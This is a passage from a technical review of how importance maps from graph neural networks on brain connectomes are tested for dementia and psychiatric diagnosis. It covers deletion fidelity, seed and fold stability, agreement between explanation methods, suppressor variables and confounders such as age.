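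Another test takes little computation and requires no known answer. It feeds the explanation back into the network and checks whether the network gives the same explanation again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, did this with four types of self-explaining network, including the GAT. On graphs with planted shapes, the links that belonged to the right answer kept their scores, while the scores of some irrelevant links changed. Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns firm scores for some links, important or unimportant, while the scores of the others depend on the surrounding links. When the explanation weakens those surrounding links, the scores that depend on them change.

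They turn this into a correction. If a link scores m₁ on the first pass and m₂ on the second, its corrected score is

m̃ = max( 0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁ )

where η sets the strength. With η = 1, a link that drops from 0.8 to 0.5 ends up at 0.56, and a link that stays at 0.8 keeps its score. This improved the explanations across their benchmarks and added about 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time. Some irrelevant links can still be stable, so a stable link in a dementia model has only passed a first check.

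They also found that pushing a network towards shorter explanations can make it less accurate. In one model, accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent under mild pressure and 81 per cent under the strongest, when the scores of the truly important links had also become unstable. A brain map showing five connections may therefore come from a worse model than one showing fifty.

A more radical approach is to design a network whose prediction is a sum of contributions from individual nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, built one called AMIGA. Each node adds one term for its features, one for the small patterns of links it belongs to, and one for the interaction of the two, and these terms add up exactly to the model's score. In an earlier additive network, a node could be credited for its neighbours' contributions.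 In the paper's example, a node that contributes nothing receives a score of 0.5 because it is next to a node that contributes 1. Grad-CAM maps of brain networks have the same flaw.

AMIGA's explanations had AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on two datasets with planted answers. Ordinary graph networks predicted better on most of the real benchmarks, but the logistic regression results on connectomes suggest that dementia models might lose little predictive performance by switching to AMIGA. Its design would need to change first, because its link patterns have no labels, so a triangle between three visual regions counts the same as one between the hippocampus, precuneus and posterior cingulate.

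### How planted answers differ from dementia

A planted pattern is usually small, local and decisive. The houses in BA-Shapes, for example, always have the same shape. The networks in Higgins and colleagues' main comparison all reached perfect accuracy, whereas dementia models on ADNI often reach 70 to 80 per cent. When Higgins and colleagues' network reached only about 80 per cent in a further test on the single-gene signal, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the true gene first in roughly 30 per cent of cases, down from 70. Scores from tests with perfect models are therefore likely to overstate how well an explanation method works on less accurate ones.

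The disease may also affect many connections slightly. Suppose 200 of the 4,005 connections in a 90-region brain each differ between patients and healthy people by 0.2 standard deviations, but overlap so much that together they carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. Together they could separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.74, which is typical of the published models. Any single connection would give an AUC of only 0.56. In a study with 50 people per group, the sampling error of each difference is also 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the effect itself. A correct map would show 200 faint connections, and a list of the top ten would depend mostly on chance.

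Even a clear planted answer may not match what the model uses. A network can recognise a house from a few of its links, and an explanation that marks only those links is faithful to the network but scores lower against the planted answer. Shin and colleagues noticed something similar on BA-Shapes, where GATT favoured the house links closest to the target node. They describe this as a known pitfall of the dataset.

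A more relevant test would use real connectomes. A researcher could take scans of healthy people, label half of them "patients" at random, and slightly weaken 200 chosen connections in that half. The scans would keep their natural redundancy and noise, but the researcher would know which connections carried the signal. Varying the size of the change would show how strong an effect must be before a given importance map identifies the weakened connections. If a map fails at the effect sizes expected in early Alzheimer's disease, its top ten regions in a real cohort of the same size deserve little weight.

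## Deletion, repeatability and agreement tests on brain-network models

Researchers can test an importance map on real scans even though nobody knows the correct map. They can delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the prediction changes. They can retrain the model, perhaps on other people, and check whether the map stays the same. They can also apply a second explanation method and compare the results. Only deletion directly tests whether the model used the highlighted regions, so a map can pass the other two tests and still misrepresent the model.

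### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

The usual measure is fidelity. Let f(G_i) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted diagnosis for person i. Let f(G_i \ m_i) be the probability of the same diagnosis after the researcher has removed the highest-scored inputs, m_i. Over N people,

fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i [ f(G_i) − f(G_i \ m_i) ]

If three people's probabilities fall from 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the fidelity is the average drop, 0.15. That number means little by itself, because removing any tenth of a connectome may lower a model's confidence. The researcher also has to remove the same number of inputs at random, many times. If random removal lowers the probability by 0.12 on average, removing the inputs the map selected lowers it by only 0.03 more.

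Even random deletion can be too weak a baseline for testing an explanation. Strong correlations make up more of the input than weak ones, so deleting them disturbs the model more. A list of the strongest connections in the average brain could therefore beat random deletion without containing any information about the model. Choosing random connections similar in strength to the listed ones would prevent this.

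Deletion tests can miss important regions when their signals overlap. Suppose a signal in either hippocampus is enough for a model to give a 90 per cent probability of dementia, and a patient has the signal in both. Deleting the left hippocampus leaves the probability at 90 per cent, and so does deleting the right one. Deleting both lowers it to 40 per cent. A researcher who deletes one region at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

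The most serious weakness of deletion tests is that the altered connectome is unlike any in the training data. Suppose the hippocampus correlates at 0.9 with both the precuneus and the posterior cingulate. The correlation between those two regions must then be at least 0.62. Deleting their connection sets it to 0, which gives a correlation matrix that no set of recordings could produce. Deleting all of a region's connections at once avoids this contradiction, but it describes a brain in which one region is unrelated to all the others, which no participant had. The model's confidence may therefore fall because the input is unusual rather than because the region is important.

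The result also depends on how a region is deleted. In the three-region brain, the hippocampus has an attention weight of 0.665 and a message of 0.1, and the posterior cingulate's new value is 0.60. Setting the message to zero lowers this value to 0.54. If the hippocampus is removed from the graph, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two regions, so the visual region's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.731 and the new value becomes 1.60. The hippocampus therefore looks unimportant or decisive depending on the deletion method, although the network is the same.

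A less disruptive option is to replace the deleted values with the healthy group's average or with values from another participant. Researchers can also delete the inputs and train a new model without them, which avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. But the new model can rely on other regions that carry the same information, so retraining measures what the data contain, not what the original model used.

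Fidelity is also a problem when a model is overconfident, because probabilities near 100 per cent barely move. If deleting a region lowers the classifier's raw score by 1, a probability of 99.0 per cent falls to 97.3, whereas a probability of 60 per cent falls to 36. Measuring the change in the raw score avoids this. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026) describes an overconfident graph attention network trained to recognise cocaine use disorder. It was 80.0 per cent accurate but gave some of its wrong answers with up to 95 per cent confidence.

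### An early deletion test on autism

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *GAT-LI*, used deletion to choose between explanation methods. They trained a GAT on data from 1,035 people in the autism dataset ABIDE, 505 of them with autism, using 110 regions and keeping every connection. The GAT was 68.0 per cent accurate in cross-validation, against 67.5 for an MLP and 66.2 for a support vector machine. They then applied a gradient-based saliency map, GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference output back to the inputs. Each method scored all 12,100 feature values (110 for each of 110 regions). The researchers set the highest-scored values to zero and recorded how the predictions changed in one of the five test folds.

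Deleting the values that GNNExplainer chose changed the predictions most. Accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent after 605 deletions and to 56.0 per cent after 2,115. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did worse because the trained model's weights and attention were similar across features, so few gradients stood out.

This is reasonable evidence that GNNExplainer suited this model better than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence that the map was right, because the researchers describe no random deletions for comparison. The fall from the model's average accuracy to 64.7 per cent is about seven people in a fold of 207, which is within the sampling error. The larger fall came after they removed more than a sixth of the feature values, which might have lowered its accuracy whichever values they chose. Each correlation also appears twice in the features, once in each region's row,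 so zeroing one copy can leave the other in place.

Hu and colleagues then compared the two groups on the ten highest-scored connections. Only three differed at the 5 per cent level, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small, but a test on groups of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The model may well have used the other seven connections, since a connection can help by cancelling noise, but the comparison gives little reason to think that those seven differ in autism.

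### Putting a number on the match between two maps

Repeatability and agreement tests both require a measure of how similar two maps are. One such measure, Kendall's τ, compares whole rankings. Suppose one training run ranks five regions in the order hippocampus, precuneus, posterior cingulate, amygdala, caudate. A second run moves the amygdala to second place and leaves the others in order. Of the ten pairs of regions, eight are in the same order in both runs and two are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

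The Jaccard index compares only the top of the list. It divides the number of regions that both lists contain by the number that appear in at least one. The top three in the first run are the hippocampus, precuneus and posterior cingulate, and in the second the hippocampus, amygdala and precuneus. They share two regions out of four, so the Jaccard index is 0.5. Some papers use the Dice coefficient instead, which is twice the number of shared regions divided by the combined length of the lists, here 4/6 or 0.67. Dice is never lower than Jaccard, so a reader has to convert one to the other before comparing papers:

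Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice)

Rank correlations such as τ can disagree with overlap measures such as the Jaccard index. An atlas with 160 regions has 12,720 pairs of regions, and only 190 of them compare two regions in the top 20. τ can therefore be high even if the top of the list changes, as long as the less important regions keep their order. The Jaccard index is sensitive to small changes at the cutoff, since a region that drops from 20th to 21st place counts as a complete miss. Both measures should also be compared with the values expected by chance. Two random top-20 lists from 160 regions share 2.5 regions on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.07.

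### When only the random seed changes

Some maps from dementia data repeat well. In *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis*, Sim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built MuHL, a model based on hyperedges, which are links that can join any number of regions. They trained it on 650 ADNI participants in five groups, the largest with 226 cognitively normal people and the smallest with 12 people with Alzheimer's dementia. The input was each person's white-matter network and the cortical thickness, glucose use, amyloid and tau of 160 regions. MuHL was 93.2 per cent accurate, against 89.2 per cent for a GAT. A second model used functional MRI from 181 people in a Parkinson's study.

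Sim and colleagues repeated the training with up to 30 random seeds and compared the regional scores:

| | ADNI, 5 runs | ADNI, 30 runs | Parkinson's, 5 runs | Parkinson's, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ, all regions | 0.798 | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.645 |
| Jaccard index, top 20 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.735 |
| Shared regions implied by the Jaccard index | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

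The average match between two runs should not depend on how many runs there are, so the 30-run figures are the better estimates. Agreement is still high, since a τ of 0.750 means that two runs put 87.5 per cent of region pairs in the same order, and they share 18 regions where chance would give 2.5. In the previous section's random-graph experiment, by contrast, GNNExplainer's scores changed with the seed although every model was perfect.

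The paper mentions no change of participants or preprocessing between these runs, so the figures measure only sensitivity to the seed. Sim and colleagues also plotted the regional scores for five ways of setting the initial weights, and the same regions peaked each time. However, they had first averaged the scores over the five cross-validation folds, which hides any difference between folds. A change of data does seem to matter. When they trained the model on one phase of ADNI and tested it on the others, accuracy was only 56.0 per cent, although this was better than the six competing models they tried. Nobody has checked whether the map would also change.

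MuHL gives each region a share in each of 16 hyperedges, uses a softmax to make the shares sum to 1, and then keeps the three largest. The researchers add up each region's row to get its importance. If they add up only the three remaining shares, as the description suggests, the score measures how strongly a region belongs to a few hyperedges. A region that belongs equally to all 16 would score 3/16, and one that belongs to only three would score 1. A transformer and a classifier come after this step, so the score, like an attention weight, doesn't show how much the region affects the prediction.

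The highest scores on the ADNI list call for caution. The globus pallidus and putamen are not among the classic early sites of Alzheimer's damage, but on both sides of the brain they score between 0.94 and 1.00, well above the hippocampus at 0.55 and 0.53. The tau tracer most used in such studies also binds to these deep structures in people without tau tangles, and a strong tracer signal could produce firm hyperedge membership in everyone. Deleting the four regions from each person's data and checking the predictions would show whether the model depends on them. The closest experiment in the paper removes one of the four types of measurement and retrains the model. Accuracy stayed between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent whichever type was missing, so the measurements overlap considerably. Sim and colleagues warn against treating the regions as causal biomarkers.

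### When the participants change

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis*, fixed the random seed at 42 and varied the participants. They trained their model with an information bottleneck, an objective that compresses the input as far as possible while keeping what predicts the diagnosis. The data were functional connectomes from 871 people in ABIDE, 403 of them with autism, and from 582 people in a dataset on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 218 of them with the diagnosis. The model, which also used age, sex, handedness and scanning site, was 78.6 per cent accurate on autism, compared with 68.9 per cent for an MLP.

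In each of ten cross-validation folds, they listed the 30 highest-scoring of 116 regions. The average Dice coefficient between folds was 0.731 for autism and 0.713 for ADHD, so two folds shared on average about 22 of their 30 regions for autism and 21 for ADHD. Two random lists would share about eight. The autism figure converts to a Jaccard index of 0.58, which is lower than MuHL's, but changing the participants is a harder test than changing the seed.

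Agreement across folds is still an easier test than agreement in a new cohort. Each fold used 80 per cent of the participants for training, so any two training sets shared at least three quarters of their people. The fixed seed probably also made agreement more likely if it gave every fold the same starting weights. A stricter test would split the cohort into two halves, train on each with a different seed, and compare the two lists.

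Li and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent (21) of the 30 autism regions appear in a reference list of 45 regions from large neuroimaging studies, but the Jaccard index they give for the same comparison, 0.484, corresponds to 24 or 25. The list covers half of the atlas's 90 regions outside the cerebellum, so 30 regions drawn at random from those 90 would include 15 from the list on average.

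The larger problem is that the reference list may not be independent of the model. Its first eight entries are the model's most important autism regions, in the order the paper describes them. The ADHD list opens with the model's top seven in the same way. A list compiled independently from earlier studies would be very unlikely to have this order. The researchers also advise tuning the compression settings partly by checking that the regions fit established knowledge, which would build a match into the result. Their stability figures do not depend on the reference list, so they are still evidence that the model finds similar regions in overlapping samples.

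### Why a stable map can still be wrong

A map that ranked regions by size would be identical for every seed and every fold, with a τ and a Jaccard index of 1, and it would contain no information about the model. Real maps can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose each run's scores are the sum of a fixed part, which comes from the average connectome, and a part that differs from run to run. The correlation between the scores of two runs is then

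r = V_fixed / (V_fixed + V_run)

where the two V terms are the variances of the two parts across regions. If the fixed part varies four times as much as the other, r is 0.80, even if the second part is pure noise. The network could use the diagnosis-related differences between people in a completely different way in each run, and the maps would still look alike.

MuHL's consistency may partly reflect brains in general rather than Alzheimer's disease. Before MuHL learns any hyperedges, a filter smooths each region's measurements along the white-matter network, and Sim and colleagues give this as one reason for the consistent result. However, the main white-matter pathways are much the same in patients and healthy people.

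Researchers can test how much of a map's stability comes from the diagnosis by shuffling the diagnoses among the participants, retraining the model, and comparing the new map with the original. A model trained on shuffled labels cannot learn anything real about the disease. If its map matches the original with a τ of 0.70, and two maps from models trained on the true diagnoses match with a τ of 0.75, almost all of the stability comes from something other than the diagnosis. The test needs no new data and resembles the scrambling test on image classifiers, which some saliency methods failed.

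A map can be faithful but unstable, because networks trained from different random seeds may rely on different regions that carry overlapping signals. Such a map can support claims about one trained network, but not about patients.

### Two explanation methods on one model

An agreement test applies two explanation methods to the same frozen network. Methods such as GNNExplainer and gradients measure different things, so they may disagree even when neither is wrong. They may also agree only because both are biased towards strong connections. Neely and colleagues' comparisons on language models, described earlier, showed that agreement can be low even between commonly used methods.

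In *Beyond Anatomy*, a study of autism classification, Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) used both gradient saliency and GNNExplainer, so they could have measured agreement between the two methods, but they report no such measure. They acknowledge that they also report no comparison across seeds and no test with shuffled diagnoses. They conclude that finding plausible regions does not rule out effects of scanner, motion, age or sex.

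Their results also show how a map can seem more credible because of the accuracy of a model it does not describe. On a balanced group of 400 people from ABIDE, a plain GCN misclassified 16 of the 60 test participants (73.3 per cent accuracy), while an ensemble of five GATs misclassified three (95.0 per cent). The published map comes from the GCN, but a reader who saw it beside the 95 per cent figure would easily connect the two.

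The 95 per cent figure is uncertain. The test participants came from the same scanning sites as the training participants, and Madani and colleagues acknowledge that test results may have influenced which version of the ensemble they kept. In a separate analysis of 1,035 people, with different preprocessing and a different atlas, the graph model BrainGAT was 58.3 per cent accurate and a support vector machine 69.4 per cent. The pipelines differ in too many ways to tell what caused the lower accuracy.

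The GCN was a model of autism, and the two regions with the highest scores in its map were the posterior cingulate (14.2 per cent) and the precuneus (11.8 per cent). In a dementia paper, the same pair would look like a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease.

### Comparing a map with an independent measurement

Researchers can also compare a map with a measurement that does not involve the network. *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Neurophysiological Validity* describes such a comparison for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field from sensors around the head. The researchers trained a GAT to classify responses in a face-perception experiment, not to detect a disease. They then compared the importance of each sensor to the GAT with two standard estimates of where in the brain the activity arose.

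The cosine similarity between the maps was 0.66 to 0.81 across participants, which looks like good agreement, but the Pearson correlation was −0.28 to +0.24, which is close to no relation. The two measures differ because the Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average first. For example, maps with the values (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.79 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5.

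Importance scores and activation strengths are usually all positive, and two unrelated positive maps have a fairly high cosine similarity. If the standard deviation of each map is between half and seven tenths of its mean, their expected similarity is roughly 0.80 to 0.67. The reported range is therefore about what unrelated maps would give. Dementia papers that report cosine similarity between importance maps need the same check.

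The peaks of the two kinds of map were between 15.2 and 89.7 millimetres apart. Some distance is unavoidable if the GAT's peak marks a sensor, because sensors sit outside the skull. The source estimates are also imperfect, since many patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same field outside it. Neither point explains a gap of nearly 90 millimetres or a negative correlation. Still, a model may legitimately classify faces from sensors far from the strongest activity if the activity there differs more between conditions. The mismatch therefore refutes the claim that the GAT's map shows where the brain responds most, but the map may still represent the GAT accurately.

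### Equal accuracy, different rankings

Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, showed on Alzheimer's data how a minor modelling choice can change an explanation without changing accuracy. They used structural MRI from 96 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease and 119 cognitively normal people. They divided each scan into 549 small blocks and calculated the similarity between every pair, which gave each person a table much like a connectome. Their classifier was a support vector machine, not a graph network, and it classified a new person by the distance between that person's table and those in the training data.

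The researchers used two ways of measuring that distance. Both start from the difference between two tables and its eigenvalues, λ, which measure how much the tables differ along each of a set of independent directions:

Frobenius distance = √(Σ λ²)  trace distance = ½ Σ |λ|

Trace distance and Frobenius distance can give different results, and nothing in the biology of Alzheimer's disease favours either. If one pair of tables differs by 0.3 along one direction and −0.3 along another, and a second pair differs by 0.1 along three directions and −0.1 along three others, the trace distance is 0.3 for both pairs. The Frobenius distance is 0.42 for the first pair and 0.24 for the second, because squaring gives more weight to a few large differences.

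Amoroso and colleagues scored each block with a deletion experiment. They suppressed the block in the table of a person the model had not trained on, recalculated the distances, and recorded the absolute change in the classifier's score. They averaged these changes over people to get a global ranking, and subtracted the average for healthy people from the average for patients to get a second ranking. The importance scores therefore describe how each classifier responds when a block is removed. They repeated the analysis on functional MRI from an autism dataset and on EEG from 36 people with Alzheimer's and 29 controls. The last two rows of the table are Spearman correlations between the ranks that the blocks, regions or electrodes received under the two distances.

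| | Alzheimer's, MRI | Autism, functional MRI | Alzheimer's, EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Frobenius distance | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| AUC, trace distance | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
| Match of global rankings | 0.779 | 0.664 | 0.842 |
| Match of patient–control rankings | 0.466 | 0.615 | 0.753 |

On the Alzheimer's MRI data, the two classifiers' AUCs differ by 0.001, but their rankings of what distinguishes patients from healthy people correlate at only 0.466. In a smaller run of the same analysis, the classifiers gave the same diagnosis to 95.3 per cent of people. Both used the same scans and cross-validation folds, so differences between samples cannot explain why their rankings differ.

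Some of the gap could come from the method, because the researchers calculated the exact effect of a deletion for the Frobenius distance but approximated it for the trace distance. On the MRI data, the approximation ranked the blocks much as the exact calculation did. The EEG result of 0.753 is the least certain. It comes from only 19 electrodes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.40 to 0.93.

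The disagreement did not come from one model being worse, and anyone who ran only one of them would have missed it. Building a graph network involves many such choices, including the atlas, the threshold, and whether to keep negative correlations. Dementia researchers could repeat the analysis under two or three defensible settings and publish only the regions that rank highly in all of them. For the MRI blocks in this study, that list would be noticeably shorter than either of the two original lists.

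## From what the model uses to what the disease does

An importance map passes the tests in the previous section if deleting its top regions changes the predictions and retraining the network gives nearly the same list. Such a map shows which regions a network of this design relies on when trained on these participants, but not whether the disease affects those regions. One rough way to check is to compare maps from separate studies of the same disorder, which should resemble each other if they describe the disorder.

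### What recurs across 65 studies

Chan and colleagues made this comparison for autism, ADHD, depression and schizophrenia. In October 2024 they searched for graph networks applied to functional MRI and found 158 records in PubMed and 480 in Scopus. Three reviewers checked the papers independently. They kept the 65 that predicted one of the four disorders from resting scans and named the features they highlighted, excluding papers that showed those features only in an unlabelled brain picture.

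Only 6 of the 65 used an objective measure of how robust their highlighted features were. Most of the measures concerned agreement between explanation methods, fidelity or the size of the explanation. The highlighted features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a few regions recurred:

| Disorder | Studies | Mean accuracy | Regions that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 42 | 76.1% | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
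| Depression | 20 | 73.6% | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | 85.4% | Medial superior frontal gyrus, left lingual gyrus, left calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate, middle frontal gyrus |
| ADHD | 4 | 71.8% | Middle frontal gyrus |

The study counts add up to more than 65 because some papers covered several disorders. Single connections matched across studies much less often than regions did. Chan and colleagues found no exact match among the autism studies and none among the depression studies. One paper found several of the same connections in two depression datasets, but it used the same model and explanation method on both. Most of those connections joined matching regions of the two hemispheres, which are strongly correlated in nearly everyone.

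Even the recurring regions are weaker evidence than they look, because random selection could produce as many. About 25 of the autism results are lists of regions, typically four or five long. A 90-region atlas has 45 region names if left and right count as one. If 25 studies each picked four of these names at random, about eight regions would appear in four or more lists, and the review found five. The precuneus is stronger evidence because it appears in seven lists, and random selection would produce a region that frequent only about one time in five. These figures are rough because the studies used different atlases.

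The studies also share participants. Most of the autism studies used ABIDE, and 16 of the 20 depression studies used subsets of one Chinese collection, so a region can recur across studies because of a peculiarity of the dataset. Different methods can also produce different maps from the same participants. One group used two methods to analyse 184 people from a schizophrenia dataset. The first highlighted connections of the left hippocampus, and the second connections of the frontal cortex and insula.

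Poor reporting probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Many papers name a few regions in passing, use different atlases, or do not publish the raw scores, so two similar maps can produce different lists of regions. Chan and colleagues ask researchers to publish every feature's score or rank in a spreadsheet, with coordinates for the top regions and the sign of the score where the method provides one.

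### Whether dementia should do better

Maps should be more consistent for Alzheimer's disease than for psychiatric disorders because its effects are larger and occur in known places. The disease destroys tissue in a fairly predictable order, starting in the medial temporal lobe. Psychiatric diagnoses rest on symptoms, and people with the same diagnosis may have different underlying biology. This argument is strongest for structural MRI and PET, which measure tissue loss and protein deposits, and weaker for functional connectomes, which measure neither directly.

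The dementia results described so far do not settle whether the regions a model uses are the ones the disease affects. The hippocampus was prominent in HOI-Brain's map, less so in MuHL's, and not significant in the graph model that Coluzzi and colleagues trained. Those three models used different kinds of scan, so some disagreement is natural. The experiment by Amoroso and colleagues is more troubling, because changing only the distance measure altered the patient–control ranking more on Alzheimer's MRI than on autism data, even though the Alzheimer's predictions were more accurate. In the review by Chan and colleagues, accuracy was highest for schizophrenia, but its maps also changed with the method.

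### A region the model uses but the disease spares

Perfect agreement between maps would still not show that the disease affects the highlighted regions. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with two measurements:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. In a dementia study, x₁ could be the strength of a hippocampal connection, and x₂ the strength of a visual connection that the disease spares but the same disturbance affects. Four people might have these values:

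| Person | Disease signal | Disturbance | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy person B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Patient C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy person D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hippocampal connection alone cannot distinguish patient A from healthy person B, and the visual connection alone cannot separate patients from healthy people because both groups average 1.5. Subtracting the visual connection from the hippocampal one identifies everyone correctly, so the best classifier gives the hippocampal connection a weight of 1 and the visual connection a weight of −1. A map of weight sizes would colour both connections equally, and an attention map would not show the minus sign either.

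This map is faithful to the classifier, which uses the visual connection and predicts worse when it is deleted. But the map doesn't show that dementia affects the visual system.

A classifier can even give the uninformative measurement the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two groups average 1.5 and −1.5 on the first measurement and do not differ on the second, and the noise in the two measurements is correlated. A classifier that uses only the first measurement gets about 93 per cent of people right. The best linear classifier uses both, gives the second twice the weight of the first, and gets about 99 per cent right.

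Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how much importance different explanation methods give it. For two measurements with noise standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and noise correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · σ₁ / σ₂

The suppressor's weight is zero if the noise is uncorrelated. It grows as the correlation rises and is largest when the suppressor is measured precisely. Functional connectomes probably meet these conditions, because breathing, head motion and scanner drift affect many regions at once.

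Deletion also gives the suppressor importance. Wilming and colleagues use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in their plots. With those variances and a correlation of 0.8, deleting the informative measurement raises the squared error by 1.02, and deleting the suppressor raises it by 0.25. Shuffling the values has a similar effect. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on artificial data, found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly when such variables were present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by considering many combinations of them, may depend on how the method handles absent inputs.

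Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the diagnosis, so they treat this as a failure of the explanation methods. Someone who wants to know what the network uses would call the same scores correct. Both views are reasonable, but a paper has to choose one, because a suppressor belongs in an explanation of the model but not in a list of biomarkers.

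### A region the disease affects but the model ignores

The opposite error is to read a low score as a sign that a region is healthy. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) explains that an Alzheimer's classifier may need only a few medial temporal regions to reach its best performance, and can then ignore other regions that the disease also damages.

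Suppose a hippocampal connection differs between patients and healthy people by one standard deviation. A posterior cingulate connection equals the hippocampal one plus independent noise of the same variance, so it differs by 0.71 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, an ordinary statistical test would almost certainly detect that difference. Yet the best classifier gives the posterior cingulate connection a weight of zero, because it adds no information once the hippocampal connection is known. A faithful map of that classifier therefore leaves out the posterior cingulate, even though it is clearly affected.

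For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a remedy for both errors. They convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each measurement reflects the signal that the model extracts. With a single output ŷ, the pattern is proportional to

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŷ)

In the four-person example, the hippocampal connection gets a positive value and the visual one gets zero. In the second case, both connections get the same value, although the classifier uses only one. The formula needs only the inputs and the model's output, so researchers can also compute it for nonlinear models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does this for kernel ridge regression. It computes the covariance between each connection and the predicted score, then averages it over 40 splits of the data. Researchers could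 do the same with the dementia score of a GAT.

This describes the participants, so it cannot replace a faithful map of what the model uses. It also weakens the case for using a network to find affected regions. For ordinary least-squares regression, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is each measurement's covariance with the diagnosis, which a researcher can compute without training a model. A covariance can also miss a connection that matters only in combination with another, and finding such combinations is a main reason for using a graph network.

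### How many people a stable pattern needs

Activation patterns are only useful if they replicate across samples. Tian and Zalesky reported in 2021 that feature importance agreed poorly between independent samples when models predicted cognition from functional connectivity, but they had at most 400 participants. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) found much better agreement with 2,600 people. The average intraclass correlation of the activation patterns between two halves of the sample was as high as 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement. That study predicted behaviour, not dementia.

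A simple calculation suggests how this might carry over. Suppose a researcher maps the difference between patients and healthy people for every connection, in standard deviations. The true differences vary across connections with variance V. With n people per group, each estimate also has a sampling variance of about 2/n. Two independent studies of that size would then produce maps that correlate at

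r = V / (V + 2/n)

| People per group | True differences vary by 0.15 SD | True differences vary by 0.30 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If dementia's effects are twice as large as those of a psychiatric disorder, a map from 50 dementia patients is nearly as repeatable as one from 300 patients with the psychiatric disorder. But these figures are for a simple group comparison. A network's weights should be less repeatable, because training can distribute weight among overlapping connections in many ways.

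*Optimizing differential identifiability improves connectome predictive modeling of cognitive deficits*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, argues that one person's connectome varies too much between measurements for functional connectivity to predict clinically useful outcomes for individuals. Longer scans and repeated sessions make the measurements more reliable. Reliability also differs across the brain, which can change how connections rank. The measured group difference is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If dementia changes a hippocampal connection by 0.8 standard deviations but its reliability is 0.4, the measured difference is 0.51. A parietal connection with a true difference of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8 would measure 0.54 and rank higher.

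Stable scores do not prove that a connection matters. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* trained prediction models on real and artificial connectomes, and feature weights varied less with its preferred generator. It cautions that low variance is necessary but not sufficient for identifying truly predictive connections. The generator learns from the same participants, so the artificial data may repeat their peculiarities and make those look stable too.

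### Age, motion, scanner and shrinkage

Unlike a suppressor, a confounder differs between the groups, but for reasons other than the disease process under study. Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not distinguish the two. A highlighted motion-related connection could mean that the network classifies patients by their movement, or that it subtracts movement from a real disease signal. Checking whether that connection differs between the groups would help to show which is happening.

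Age is the simplest example. Suppose a connection weakens by 0.03 standard deviations per year in healthy ageing, dementia does not affect it, and the patients are five years older on average. The groups will then differ by 0.15 standard deviations on that connection. Twenty such independent connections would together give an AUC of about 0.68 without any information about dementia. The map would highlight connections that change with age, and ageing, like dementia, affects parts of the default mode network. Chan and colleagues found that most of the psychiatric studies did not account for age or sex. OASIS-3 has the same risk because its age range is very wide.

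Matching the groups by age avoids the problem but leaves a smaller sample. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of age from the training participants alone and subtract it. However, age is the main risk factor for dementia, so subtracting everything that changes with age may also remove some of the effect of the disease.

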